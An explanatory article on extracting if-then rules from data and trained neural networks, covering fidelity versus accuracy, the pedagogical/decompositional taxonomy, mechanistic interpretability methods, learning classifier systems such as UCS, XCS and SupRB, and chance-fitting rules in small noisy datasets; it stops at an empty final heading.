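# Rule extraction from data and trained models, compared with probing and mechanistic interpretability

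## What it means to describe a learned model by rules

Rule extraction is a group of machine-learning methods that express what a program has learned from examples as a list of if-then statements. People want it mostly for artificial neural networks, which store what they have learned in anywhere from hundreds to billions of numerical weights. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, gave three reasons why people cannot read such a model directly: it has too many parameters, the effect of one input often depends on the values of others, and the properties that a person would recognise tend to be represented across many parts of the network. Rules are easier to dispute, because a physician who disagrees with one can point to the condition that is wrong.

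### Rules and rule sets

Suppose a hospital has records of 200 patients who came in with a chest infection. Each record states whether the patient was over 65, was breathless and had low blood oxygen, and whether he or she turned out to need a bed. A program might learn this from them:

- IF over 65 AND breathless THEN admit
- IF low oxygen THEN admit
- otherwise, send home

Each of the first two lines is a rule, and the three lines together are a rule set. A rule's coverage is the number or share of cases that meet its conditions. If 30 of the 200 patients are both over 65 and breathless, the first rule covers 30 cases, or 15%. If 27 of those 30 needed a bed, the rule is 90% accurate on the cases it covers. If the second rule covers 20 patients, including 12 already covered by the first, the two rules together cover 38 patients and the default line applies to the other 162.

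Both rules lead to the same outcome, so they fit into one formula:

admit = (over 65 AND breathless) OR (low oxygen)

This OR of ANDs is called disjunctive normal form (DNF), and any unordered set of rules for one outcome has this form. In an ordered rule list, a rule applies only if every rule above it has failed, so converting the list to DNF requires adding those failures to the rule's conditions. Decision trees, which sort cases by one question after another, are easy to convert because each path from the top of the tree to an answer is an AND. Al Iqbal (2011), in *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, gives a small tree with two paths to the same class, "A = yes and B = yes" and "A = yes and B = no". Joining them with OR gives the DNF for that class, which simplifies to "A = yes" because the answer to B makes no difference.

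### Three activities under one name

"Extracting rules" can mean learning them directly from the hospital's records, with no other model involved. Standard decision-tree programs do this, as do learning classifier systems, which evolve a population of rules with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection. The resulting rules describe the data. They show which combinations of age, breathlessness and oxygen went together with admission in these 200 people, including any patterns that arose by chance.

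Rule extraction can also mean imitating an existing model. If the hospital uses a neural network to decide on admissions, a researcher can feed it patient records, real or invented, and fit rules to its outputs. These rules are a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for a complicated one, and they describe the network's input-output behaviour. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presents TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network in this way and grows a decision tree from the outputs.

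Al Iqbal objects that learning a tree from a network is roundabout, because the network is itself not fully accurate and the original records are available. One reply, which Craven makes, is that networks predict better than tree and rule learners on some problems. A network can also label as many new cases as the researcher makes up, and its labels contain no noise or contradictions, as Robert Andrews, Alan Tickle and Joachim Diederich note in their chapter of Dybowski and Gant's *Clinical applications of artificial neural networks* (2001). The original records also cannot show what the network does, if that is what the researcher wants to know.

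The remaining meaning is to open the network and derive rules from its internal parts, in which case the rules describe the computation. A network consists of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers that reach it by weights, adds them up together with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation:

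aᵢ = s(Σⱼ wᵢⱼaⱼ + θᵢ)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron j to neuron i, θᵢ is the bias, and s is a threshold or a smooth S-shaped curve that approximates one. Craven works through a network with a single such neuron. It has five yes-or-no inputs, x1 to x5, with weights 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4 and a bias of −9, and its output y is 1 whenever the total is above zero. Three rules describe it exactly:

- IF x1 AND x2 AND x3 THEN y
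- IF x1 AND x2 AND NOT x5 THEN y
- IF x1 AND x3 AND NOT x5 THEN y

In the rule with x1, x2 and NOT x5, the first two inputs contribute 6 + 4 = 10, and the bias brings the total down to 1. With x5 off, no remaining input has a negative weight, so the total cannot fall below 1. Without the condition on x5, the total could fall to −3 and the rule would be false. The fourth input has weight 0 and appears in none of the rules. The three rules can be combined into one: x1 AND at least 2 of (x2, x3, NOT x5). The part after AND is an M-of-N condition, which holds when at least M of N listed conditions hold.

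For a single neuron, imitation would give the same rules, since a researcher could try all 32 combinations of inputs. The two approaches can give different rules once a network has hidden neurons, which sit between the inputs and the outputs. Two networks can give the same answer for every possible patient but reach it by different intermediate steps. Fitting rules to the answers would then produce the same rules for both networks, even though the rules for their hidden neurons would differ.

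### Accuracy and fidelity

Let f be the trained model, g the rule set, and yᵢ the true outcome for case xᵢ in a test set of n cases. The expression 1[...] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

accuracy of g = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[g(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

fidelity of g to f = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)]

Fidelity is the fraction of cases in which the rules g give the same output as the trained model f, or the mean of 1[f(x) = g(x)]. It does not depend on the true outcomes. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes the same quantity as one minus the probability that the rules and the network disagree. Rules learned directly from data have an accuracy but no fidelity, because there is no model for them to agree with.

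When f and g agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so their accuracies can differ by at most 1 minus the fidelity. If a network is correct for 90 of 100 patients and the rules agree with it on 95, the rules are correct for between 85 and 95.

Fidelity should be measured by comparing the network and the rules case by case. Andrews, Tickle and Diederich, in the 2001 chapter, describe it as the percentage agreement between the test performance of the network and that of the rules, which a reader could take as a comparison of two scores. Comparing scores would be too weak a test, because a network and a rule set can each be right about 90 of 100 patients and still disagree about 20, if they make their ten mistakes on different patients.

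Zhou objected that researchers demanded both high accuracy and high fidelity to the network, which is sometimes impossible. When the network is wrong about a patient, the rules either reproduce the mistake and lose accuracy or correct it and lose fidelity. Several groups had found that extracted rules generalised better than the original network, and pushing fidelity to 100% would have lost that gain. Zhou proposed settling the purpose first. Someone who uses a network to obtain an accurate, readable model should disregard fidelity, while someone who wants to understand the network should disregard accuracy and has no reason to prefer rules that outperform it. This seems right, though even perfect agreement on a test set doesn't show how the network reaches its answers.

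### The taxonomy of Andrews, Diederich and Tickle

By the mid-1990s there were enough algorithms to need sorting, and Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed a scheme in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995). Later reviews still build on it, among them El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*. The scheme has five criteria:

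| Criterion | What it records |
|---|---|
| Expressive power | The form of the rules: plain if-then, M-of-N, or fuzzy rules, whose conditions ("temperature is high") can be partly true |
| Translucency | How much the method uses of the network's internal structure |
| Portability | Whether the method works on any trained network or needs a special design or training procedure |
| Quality of the rules | Accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility |
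| Algorithmic complexity | How the computing effort grows with the size of the problem |

Comprehensibility here is measured by the number of rules and of conditions per rule, which is easy to compute but only a rough guide to whether a person understands them. Consistency has two definitions. In the 2001 chapter, a method is consistent if repeated runs on the same trained network produce the same rules. Zhou requires rules extracted after different training sessions to give the same classifications, which is a harder test because retraining can change the network itself. El Mekkaoui and colleagues add completeness, the share of cases the rules cover, which is also called coverage. Andrews, Tickle and Diederich do not expect any method to do well on every criterion at once. For a patient monitor, they would put accuracy and fidelity first and accept rules that are harder to read.

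Most of the literature uses only the translucency criterion, which yields three classes of method. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and work from its inputs and outputs, so they are the imitation described above. TREPAN is one. Decompositional methods write rules for each hidden and output neuron and then combine them. In another of Craven's examples the output neuron fires if any of three hidden neurons does, and the hidden neurons fire for "x1 AND x2", for "x2 AND x3 AND x4" and for "x5". Substituting these into the output rule gives a description in terms of the inputs alone:

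y = (x1 AND x2) OR (x2 AND x3 AND x4) OR x5

This works only if each neuron's activation is close enough to a yes or a no to serve as a rule's conclusion.

Eclectic methods combine the two. They use knowledge of the network's architecture or weights to complement a symbolic learning algorithm, according to the 1995 definition quoted in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning* (2018). One example is DEDEC, which Al Iqbal describes as first analysing the weights to find which inputs an output depends on, then using that analysis to guide how it learns rules from cases.

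Pedagogical methods work on almost any model. Hailesilassie (2016), in *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks*, recommends them for deep networks because the number of hidden layers does not affect them, whereas decompositional methods must process the layers one at a time. But Al Iqbal argues that a method that ignores a network's structure cannot take full advantage of what the network has learned.

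The boundaries between these classes are not sharp. Tickle and colleagues later added a fourth class, compositional, for methods that turn recurrent networks (networks that process sequences) into finite-state machines, because these methods did not fit the other three. Craven calls pedagogical methods "global" and decompositional ones "local", but in current writing a global explanation covers a model's behaviour as a whole and a local one covers its decision on a single case. The taxonomy does not cover rules learned directly from data.

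### Features, probes, ablation and circuits

Mechanistic interpretability is a newer approach related to decompositional extraction. A 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, defines it as reverse engineering a network's computations into algorithms and concepts that people can understand. Its practitioners soon found it difficult to use neurons as units of description, because one neuron may respond both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. A rule that includes the condition "neuron 12 is active" then has no clear meaning.

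The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more properties than they have neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. The review illustrates it with a toy network that encodes five properties in two numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. The two numbers can hold more properties when each one is rarer in the data, because rare properties seldom interfere with one another. This hypothesis underlies the modern notion of a feature as a direction in activation space, a particular weighted combination of neurons that represents some property of the input. That notion is a working assumption with known exceptions. Engels and colleagues found that some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which no single direction can capture.

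A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from a network's activations, for instance whether the patient is over 65. The question is whether the information is present at that point in the network. The researcher has to pick the property beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that requirement. It is a second model that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, ... and rewrites each vector of activations h as a sum of a few of them:

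h ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + ... , with most of the c's equal to zero

With an SAE the question is which features the network has, and people have to work out afterwards what each of them means.

Neither method shows that the network uses what it represents. To test this, researchers use ablation, in which they set a neuron, a feature or a larger part to zero or to its average value and see how the output changes. If removing an "over 65" feature leaves admissions unchanged, either the decision did not depend on it or another part made up for the loss. In circuit analysis, researchers try to find a circuit, a set of connected parts that together carry out a behaviour, and work out how the result of one step feeds into the next. Of all these methods, circuit analysis comes closest to the aim of decompositional rule extraction, though it usually produces a diagram of components rather than a list of if-then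 statements.

### A short history

John Holland introduced classifier systems in the 1970s. Rule extraction from networks began in 1988, when Stephen Gallant built expert systems that used a neural network as their knowledge base and needed a way to explain their conclusions. El Mekkaoui and colleagues collected 89 papers on the subject and found that activity surged in the 1990s, declined, and then revived in recent years. They tentatively attribute the decline to fading interest in neural networks. Nearly all the early methods dealt with small networks. Of the 14 algorithms in Hailesilassie's summary table, only DeepRED targeted a deep network. Mechanistic interpretability took shape from about 2018, first on image classifiers and then on language models. It describes models in terms of features and circuits.

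## How a learning classifier system finds its rules

A learning classifier system (LCS) scores each rule in its population on the training cases and uses a genetic algorithm to build new rules from the better ones. In the Michigan design, named after the university where John Holland worked, the whole population is the model. Since the 1980s, researchers have tested these systems on a logic problem called the multiplexer, whose smaller versions a person can work through by hand.

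### The 6-bit multiplexer

The input is a string of six bits. The first two form an address that selects one of the other four, which are called data bits. The correct answer is the value of the selected bit. Address 00 selects the first data bit, 01 the second, 10 the third and 11 the fourth. For the input 00 1011 the answer is 1, and for 10 1101 it is 0.

LCS rules traditionally use the symbol # for "any value". The rule 00 1### → 1 means that if both address bits are 0 and the first data bit is 1, the answer is 1, whatever the other three bits are. Eight such rules solve the problem:

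| Address | Rule for answer 0 | Rule for answer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 0### → 0 | 00 1### → 1 |
| 01 | 01 #0## → 0 | 01 #1## → 1 |
| 10 | 10 ##0# → 0 | 10 ##1# → 1 |
| 11 | 11 ###0 → 0 | 11 ###1 → 1 |

Each rule fixes three bits and leaves three free, so it covers 2³ = 8 inputs. The eight rules don't overlap, so together they cover all 8 × 8 = 64 inputs. The four rules for answer 1, joined by OR, are a DNF for the multiplexer.

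The problem is harder than its size suggests, because no single bit is much use alone. Given only the address, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and guessing that it equals the first data bit is right for only 40 of the 64 inputs. The effect of a data bit depends on the address, which geneticists call epistasis. Different data bits also matter for different groups of inputs, which is called heterogeneity. A method that judged the bits one at a time would discard the address bits, although all eight rules need them.

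### One training step

*Survival-LCS* (Woodward, Bandhey and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps that Michigan systems share before adapting them to predict survival times. Suppose the next training case is 00 1011, with the answer 1, and the population holds four rules. The accuracies below assume that all 64 inputs occur equally often.

| Rule | Inputs covered | Accuracy | Fits 00 1011? | Predicts the right answer? |
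|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 1#1# → 1 | 4 | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0# 1### → 1 | 16 | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| #0 #0## → 0 | 16 | 0.5 | yes | no |
| 11 ###1 → 1 | 8 | 1 | no | – |

The system first compares the case with every rule. The rules whose conditions fit form the match set, written [M], which here contains the first three rules. Matching depends only on a rule's conditions, so a match set can contain rules whose predictions contradict each other.

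If the match set is empty, the system creates a rule by covering. It copies the case and its answer, then randomly replaces some of the case's values with #. The population starts empty, so the first case always triggers covering. From 00 1011 it might produce 00 1#1# → 1, the first rule in the table. Each such rule fits at least one real case, which keeps the search away from combinations that never occur in the data.

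Next, the system splits the match set, putting rules that predict the known answer into the correct set, [C], and the rest into the incorrect set. In the example, the rules 00 1#1# → 1 and 0# 1### → 1 go into [C], and #0 #0## → 0 goes into the incorrect set.

The system then updates the record of every rule in the match set. A rule's accuracy is

accuracy = (times in the correct set) / (times in the match set)

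If the rule 0# 1### → 1 had matched 19 earlier cases and been right about 14 of them, this correct prediction brings its accuracy to 15/20 = 0.75. Cases that a rule does not match don't affect its accuracy. Most systems update the accuracy one case at a time, although Woodward and colleagues score each new rule once on the entire training set.

From the accuracy the system computes a fitness, which decides how often the genetic algorithm uses the rule. Kovacs, Edakunni and Brown (2011), in *Accuracy Exponentiation in UCS and its Effect on Voting Margins*, analyse the formula in UCS, the "sUpervised Classifier System":

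fitness = γ × accuracy^ν

The factor γ is 0.01 for a rule that has matched fewer than ten cases and 1 afterwards, so that a rule with two lucky hits does not count as perfect. The exponent ν is nearly always 10, which turns an accuracy of 0.75 into a fitness of 0.056 and an accuracy of 0.5 into 0.001. In an earlier experiment that Kovacs and colleagues cite, on an 11-bit multiplexer, UCS never did better than random guessing with ν = 5 but reached 100% accuracy on the training data with ν = 10 or more. One reason a high exponent helps is that some versions pick parents with a probability proportional to fitness. Between two rules with accuracies of 0.75 and 0.5, the better one has a 60% chance of being picked when ν = 1 and a 98% chance when ν = 10.

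Subsumption follows the update and removes redundant rules. One rule can absorb another if it makes the same prediction, covers every input that the other covers, and is at least as accurate. In the example, no rule absorbs another yet. The rule 0# 1### → 1 covers every input that 00 1#1# → 1 covers, but it is less accurate.

The genetic algorithm now selects two parents from the correct set, which here has only two members. It copies them, swaps part of the copies' conditions (crossover) and changes a few positions at random (mutation). If crossover swaps everything after the second bit, the parents 00 1#1# and 0# 1### produce the offspring 00 1### and 0# 1#1#. The offspring 00 1### → 1 is one of the eight rules in the solution. Mutation could also have produced it by changing the last 1 in 00 1#1# to #. Both offspring enter the population, and the parents stay.

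Finally, if the population exceeds its maximum size, the system deletes rules at random, with low-fitness rules more likely to be chosen. The rule #0 #0## → 0 is the most likely to be deleted, since it is right only half the time. Many systems are also more likely to delete rules in crowded match or correct sets, so that rules for rare kinds of cases survive.

### How an over-specific rule gives way to a general one

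Once 00 1### → 1 has matched enough cases to establish its accuracy, it can subsume 00 1#1# → 1. The system deletes the more specific rule and raises the general rule's numerosity, the number of copies it stands for. Crossover or mutation has to produce the general rule before subsumption can remove the specific versions. Some systems also apply subsumption to new rules. If a parent already covers every case its offspring would match, the system raises the parent's numerosity instead of adding the offspring.

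The UCS fitness formula has no term for generality, yet general rules take over even without subsumption. Kovacs and colleagues explain that this happens because UCS selects parents from the rules that apply to the current case. The rule 00 1### → 1 applies to 8 of the 64 inputs, while 00 1#1# → 1 applies to only 4. Both are perfectly accurate, so they have the same fitness at any one selection, but the general rule is a candidate parent twice as often. Deletion works on the whole population and gives the specific rule no compensating advantage. Generalization stops at 00 1### → 1 because going on to 0# 1### → 1 would cut the accuracy to 0.75 and the fitness to 0.056.

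*A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* (Bull, 2014) quotes Stewart Wilson's original statement of this argument, which he called the generalization hypothesis, and reports a later formal analysis by Butz and colleagues. If the rules in a random population specify a fraction s of their positions on average, those that apply to a given case specify only s/(2 − s) on average. When s is 1/2, the applicable rules specify 1/3 of their positions, so selecting parents from them already favours general rules.

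This process doesn't guarantee that the population ends up with exactly the eight rules. Suppose mutation had changed the first bit of 00 1#1# instead of the fifth. The result, #0 1#1# → 1, is always correct because the address is either 00, which selects the first data bit, or 10, which selects the third, and both bits are 1. It covers eight inputs, as many as any rule in the solution, and no rule in the solution covers all eight of them, so none can absorb it. There are eight such rules, one for each answer and each pair of addresses that differ in one bit. In *LCS-DIVE*, Zhang, Lynch and colleagues (2021) mention such accurate but non-optimal rules as one reason their results on the 6-bit problem were less clean than expected.

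Some problems don't allow any generalisation. In the parity problem, the answer depends on whether the number of 1s is odd, so changing any bit changes the answer. Every rule with a # is therefore wrong for half the inputs it matches, and an accurate description of 6-bit parity needs 64 rules, one per input.

### Why XCS rewards accuracy

Holland designed classifier systems for reinforcement learning, in which a program receives rewards for its actions but is never told which action is right. In his standard design of 1980, each rule had a strength, a running measure of the reward it had brought in, which served as its fitness. This favours unreliable rules that earn large rewards over reliable rules that earn small ones. Suppose a correct action earns 1,000 points in some situations and 200 in others. A rule that is right half the time in the 1,000-point situations earns 500 on average,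 while one that is always right in the 200-point situations earns only 200. The first rule is therefore fitter, and its offspring crowd out the second.

Wilson's XCS (1995) gives each rule a prediction p of the reward and tracks ε, the average size of its error. The careless rule predicts 500 and is off by 500 every time, while the reliable one predicts 200 and is never off. Fitness depends only on the error, through an accuracy κ. In the version that Wilson adopted by 1998, κ is

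κ = 1 if ε is below a tolerance ε₀, and otherwise κ = α(ε/ε₀)^−ν

where α and ν are constants. A rule's fitness is a running average of its share of the total accuracy among the rules that recommended the same action. Wilson had first tried a plain step, with one low value for every inaccurate rule. He dropped it, according to Kovacs and colleagues, because it gave the genetic algorithm little guidance on how to improve a bad rule. Bull points out that the idea was partly a return to Holland's first program, from 1978, which had marked down rules for promising too much reward.

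XCS judges a rule only by how accurately it predicts its reward, so it also keeps rules that are reliably wrong. The rule 00 1### → 0 always earns a reward of zero, and if it predicts zero, it is perfectly accurate. XCS therefore learns the value of every action in every situation, which takes 16 rules instead of eight for the 6-bit multiplexer. This is useful when the program has to compare actions, but unnecessary when the training data already contain the right answers. UCS (2003) avoids it by breeding only from the correct set. Bull reports that UCS learned faster than XCS on several benchmarks, but XCS did better on a few real datasets. One suggested reason was that UCS didn't share fitness among overlapping rules, and adding fitness sharing did improve it.

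### How the rules make a prediction

After training, the system stops changing its rules. For a new case it forms a match set as before, but now the matching rules may disagree, so it holds a vote. In the original UCS the support for an answer is the average fitness of the matching rules that predict it. Other systems also give a rule more weight if its numerosity is high. Schönberner, Shiraishi and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Advances in Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning (2024 to 2026)*, present one formula that fits most systems of this kind:

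f(x) = Σₖ mₖ(x) γₖ fₖ(x)

Here mₖ(x) is 1 if rule k matches the case x and 0 if not, fₖ(x) is what that rule predicts, and γₖ is its weight in the mixture. (This γ is unrelated to the one in the UCS fitness.)

Kovacs and colleagues give an example in which the outcome depends on ν. Adapted to hospital admissions, three rules match a patient. Two say "admit", with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, and one says "send home", with an accuracy of 0.8. With ν = 1, the support for admission is (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7 and the support for sending the patient home is 0.8, so the patient goes home. With ν = 10, the values are about 0.17 and 0.11, so the patient is admitted. (The text of their paper swaps the two winners, but its formula gives these results.) The rules and their accuracies are the same in both cases, so a physician who read all three would also need to know how the system converts accuracy into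 votes to work out the decision.

### Populations of whole rule sets

Pittsburgh systems, which go back to work by Kenneth De Jong and Stephen Smith at the University of Pittsburgh around 1980, treat an entire rule set as one individual. The genetic algorithm keeps a population of rule sets, tests each as a model, recombines the best, and finally returns the best one. The designer can keep rule sets small by rewarding small size in the fitness function or by fixing the number of rules. A Michigan system uses one large population of rules as both the finished model and the raw material for the search, so it tends to contain many more rules than the problem requires.

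The Pittsburgh design has two drawbacks. Testing one individual requires running a whole model. Each set of rules also gets a single score, so if one rule improves while another gets worse, the improvement may not show in the score and the next generation can lose it.

*Pittsburgh Learning Classifier Systems for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Bishop, Gallagher and Browne, 2022) compared the two designs on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into holes. It used grids of 4 × 4, 8 × 8 and 12 × 12 cells, each with four probabilities of slipping sideways, from 0 to 0.5. A rule covers a rectangle of cells and recommends a move. The main Pittsburgh system, PPL-ST, evolved rule sets with a fixed length of 7, 21 or 42 rules, depending on the grid, while XCS could hold up to 700, 2,100 or 4,200 rules.

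PPL-ST performed better than XCS in six of the twelve environments, equally well in two and worse in four. Bishop and colleagues had predicted that it would consistently outperform XCS as the paths got longer and the ice more slippery. They rejected that prediction, though PPL-ST did perform better on all three grids at the highest slip probability. The difference in the number of rules was much clearer. On the 8 × 8 grid with a slip probability of 0.3, PPL-ST used an average of 18.4 rules to determine the best move in each cell, while XCS used 272.2, and PPL-ST also performed better there. The XCS count would have been higher if it had included the rules XCS keeps for inferior moves. However, PPL-ST could not use more than 21 rules, so the experiment mainly shows that 21 were enough.

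PPL-ST needed a lot of computation. One run on the 12 × 12 grid with slipping took about 576 million games, which Bishop and colleagues say was several orders of magnitude more than XCS needed.

### SupRB

Michael Heider and colleagues at the University of Augsburg developed the Supervised Rule-based Learning System (SupRB) to get small models without evolving whole rule sets from scratch. In *Disentangling the Model Selection Tasks for Improved Explainability*, Heider (2025) explains that the motivation came from asking people involved in a manufacturing process what they would need from a model. They preferred an explainable one, and LCSs seemed to suit their needs, but the leading systems could not produce models of the form they wanted.

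SupRB alternates between two separate phases, finding good rules and choosing among them. In the first phase, it places a new rule around a training case, favouring cases that the current model predicts badly, and repeatedly widens the rule's boundaries at random. It keeps the versions that best combine low error with a large covered region, then adds the finished rule to a pool and never changes it again. In the second phase, a genetic algorithm selects a subset of the pool, scoring each subset by its error and number of rules. Because a rule's score does not depend on any other rule, it is easier to explain why the rule has the form it does.

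Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Independent Rule Fitnesses in a Learning Classifier System*, compared SupRB with XCSF, a version of XCS that predicts numbers. In both systems, each rule has an interval for every input and a linear formula that applies when every input falls within its interval. They ran each system 64 times on each of four datasets. The errors below are mean squared errors on a standardised scale.

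| Dataset | Rules, SupRB | Rules, XCSF | Error, SupRB | Error, XCSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 2.7 | 2,253 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
| Airfoil noise | 26.4 | 962 | 0.190 | 0.115 |
| Concrete strength | 22.3 | 563 | 0.142 | 0.169 |
| Cooling load of buildings | 12.8 | 1,029 | 0.029 | 0.039 |

XCSF was significantly more accurate on the first two datasets and SupRB on the last, cooling load, while the difference on concrete was not significant. SupRB's win on cooling load depends on a few very bad XCSF runs that raised XCSF's mean error; in the median run, XCSF had the lower error. A Bayesian analysis of all four datasets gave a 63% probability that XCSF is the more accurate system and a 28% probability that SupRB is. Heider and colleagues consider this inconclusive, though it leans towards XCSF. On airfoil noise, SupRB's small model had an error about 65% higher than XCSF's.

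XCSF had fallen into a cycle of creating rules by covering and soon deleting them, which kept its population near the maximum size long after its error had stopped falling. The only clean-up was removing rules that had never matched a case. Without this cycle, XCSF would probably have had fewer rules, though hardly as few as 3 to 26.

HEROS, a later system described by Schönberner and colleagues, combines the designs in a similar way. It evolves rules in the Michigan manner, then assembles them into sets in the Pittsburgh manner. Its final populations were far smaller than those of ExSTraCS 2.0, a descendant of UCS for biomedical data, but it was less successful on three of five multiplexer problems.

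### Getting knowledge out of a large population

Most LCS work still produces large populations of rules. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 500 rules for the 6-bit multiplexer, 2,000 for the 11-bit one and 10,000 for the 70-bit one, although 8, 16 and 128 would be enough. These limits count copies, so the number of different rules can be lower. Their system reached 100% test accuracy on all three problems, but a person would learn little from reading 10,000 rules.

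After training, compaction removes rules that have too little experience to be trusted or that other rules make redundant, usually only if the population's overall accuracy does not fall. The compacted population is easier to read, but it is a slightly different model, so it makes sense to check its fidelity to the original.

Attribute tracking, also called feature tracking, leaves the rules alone and records which inputs they use for each case. Every training case has a row of scores, one per input. Whenever the case comes up in training, the system looks at the correct set and updates the scores of the inputs that its rules specify:

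new score = old score + 0.1 × (current value − old score)

Old contributions fade, so the scores mostly reflect the better rules from late in training. For the case 00 1011, the two address bits and the first data bit should end up with high scores and the other three data bits with low ones. The scores form a table the same size as the dataset, showing which features mattered in each case.

LCS-DIVE, software by Zhang and colleagues, automates the analysis of this table. It trains ten models on overlapping parts of the data, averages their scores, and groups cases with similar rows by hierarchical clustering, which merges the closest groups step by step. A statistical test sets an upper limit on the number of groups, and the program then suggests the number beyond which further splitting brings little improvement. On the 11-bit multiplexer, the upper limit was 52. The program suggested 8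 groups, one for each address, and they matched the true groups exactly. On the 70-bit version, it suggested 65 groups, although there are 64.

The software also clusters the rules themselves by which inputs they specify, and draws a network in which a thick line joins two inputs that often occur in the same rule. For the 11-bit multiplexer, the three address bits are strongly linked to each other and more weakly to the data bits, which have almost no links among themselves. Compaction improves these pictures. Without it, LCS-DIVE sorted the 11-bit rules into 18 clusters, and with it the suggested number was closer to the ideal eight. Compaction does not affect the tracking scores, which accumulate during training.

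The method is less dependable with other data. Zhang and colleagues simulated 21 genetic datasets with known patterns and found that the method consistently suggested too many groups, especially when the data were noisy or contained only one group. Some of the extra groups consisted of cases that broke the pattern, and these groups can be recognised because the model's test accuracy within them is close to zero. The scores still separated relevant inputs from irrelevant ones throughout. But two inputs whose effects add up and two that interact produce similar pictures, so Zhang and colleagues advise running a separate statistical test before claiming an interaction.

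### Are these systems interpretable by design?

People who work on LCSs often describe them as interpretable by design. This is true of a single rule, since a reader can see what 00 1### → 1 predicts, count the cases it covers and check how often it is right. Nothing is hidden either, since anyone can list the rules that match a case and recompute the vote.

Whether that list explains the prediction depends on the problem. Once the system has fully learned a multiplexer problem, every accurate rule that matches a case gives the same answer, so any one of them is a sufficient reason for that answer. With noisy data no rule is perfect, and a prediction may come from dozens of rules that overlap, contradict each other and use different inputs. The explanation is then a weighted sum, and quoting only the most sensible-looking rule would misrepresent how the prediction was made. Attribute tracking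 makes such a population easier to understand by summarising the rules statistically, much as one would summarise a model that was not made of rules.

How easily a person can trace a decision depends more on the system's specific design than on whether it is an LCS. PPL-ST selects each move using only the matching rule with the highest strength (its predicted reward minus a penalty for variability), rather than a vote, so a person can trace the move to one rule. To see why that rule was selected, the person also needs the strengths of the other matching rules.

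Heider and colleagues write that an LCS can be hard to interpret because of the number of rules, the encoding of their conditions or the complexity of the formulas inside them. One of their rules for concrete strength illustrates the problem of complex formulas. It comes from a model with only 23 rules and covers 84 training cases. The rule has an interval for each of the eight inputs and a linear formula with eight coefficients and a constant. An engineer can read off that within these ranges more cement goes with stronger concrete and more water with weaker. To check the predicted strength of a particular mixture, the engineer also has to find out which of the other 22 rules match it and how much weight each of them has.

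## Finding rules in small and noisy datasets

Multiplexer data contain no errors, and a researcher can generate as many cases as needed. A study of a rare cancer may have 100 patients, thousands of measurements for each, and outcomes that the measurements only partly determine. A program that tries enough combinations of those measurements will find rules that fit the patients perfectly but only by chance.

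### How many rules fit by chance

Imagine a dataset of 100 cases with 20 attributes. Each attribute takes one of three values with equal probability, independently of the others. A coin flip decides the label of each case, so there is nothing to learn. Simple arithmetic gives the number of rules that will still make no mistakes. (The figures in this example are calculations and do not come from a study.)

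A rule with two conditions can use any of 190 pairs of attributes and any of nine combinations of values, which makes 1,710 candidates. Each has a probability p = 1/9 of matching a given case. Suppose the rule predicts label 1. It makes a mistake if it matches a case whose label is 0, which has probability p/2, so the probability of no mistakes in 100 cases is (1 − p/2)¹⁰⁰. That figure includes the possibility that the rule matches no cases at all, which has probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ and shouldn't count as a fit. The rule could equally well predict label 0, so the result doubles:

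expected number of perfect rules = candidates × 2[(1 − p/2)¹⁰⁰ − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰]

| Conditions | Candidate rules | Cases matched on average | Perfect by chance | Perfect and covering 5 or more cases | Perfect and covering 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 33 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 1,710 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 30,780 | 3.7 | 8,100 | 390 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 392,445 | 1.2 | 196,000 | 180 | almost 0 |

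Short rules are preferable in small samples because each extra condition multiplies the number of candidate rules and leaves fewer cases that could disprove each one. If the data contained a true rule with three conditions, it would cover about four cases and be indistinguishable from 8,100 rules that fit by chance. A true rule with one condition would cover about 33 cases, and almost no other rule would fit as well by chance.

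Adding cases greatly reduces the number of rules that look perfect by chance. With 3,000 attributes instead of 20, there are about 40 million candidate rules with two conditions. About three of them would be expected to be perfect by chance in 300 cases, compared with about 0.0000001 in 600 cases.

Noise makes the problem worse. Even a true rule is sometimes wrong in noisy data, so a search has to allow some errors to find it, and this lets in many more rules that fit by chance. If all 1,710 rules with two conditions covered exactly 11 cases, fewer than two would be perfect by chance, but about 110 would be right at least nine times out of 11. The table has 11 perfect rules, more than this estimate, because most of them cover fewer cases than average.

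In small, noisy datasets, the fitness formula of UCS can favor a rule that fits a few cases by chance over a true rule. With the usual exponent of 10, a rule that is right about all four of its cases has a fitness of 1, while a true rule that is right 80% of the time has a fitness of 0.11. UCS discounts the fitness of rules with few matches, but this gives little protection because training repeats the same cases, so a rule that covers four cases reaches ten matches in the third round.

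### Defences against chance rules

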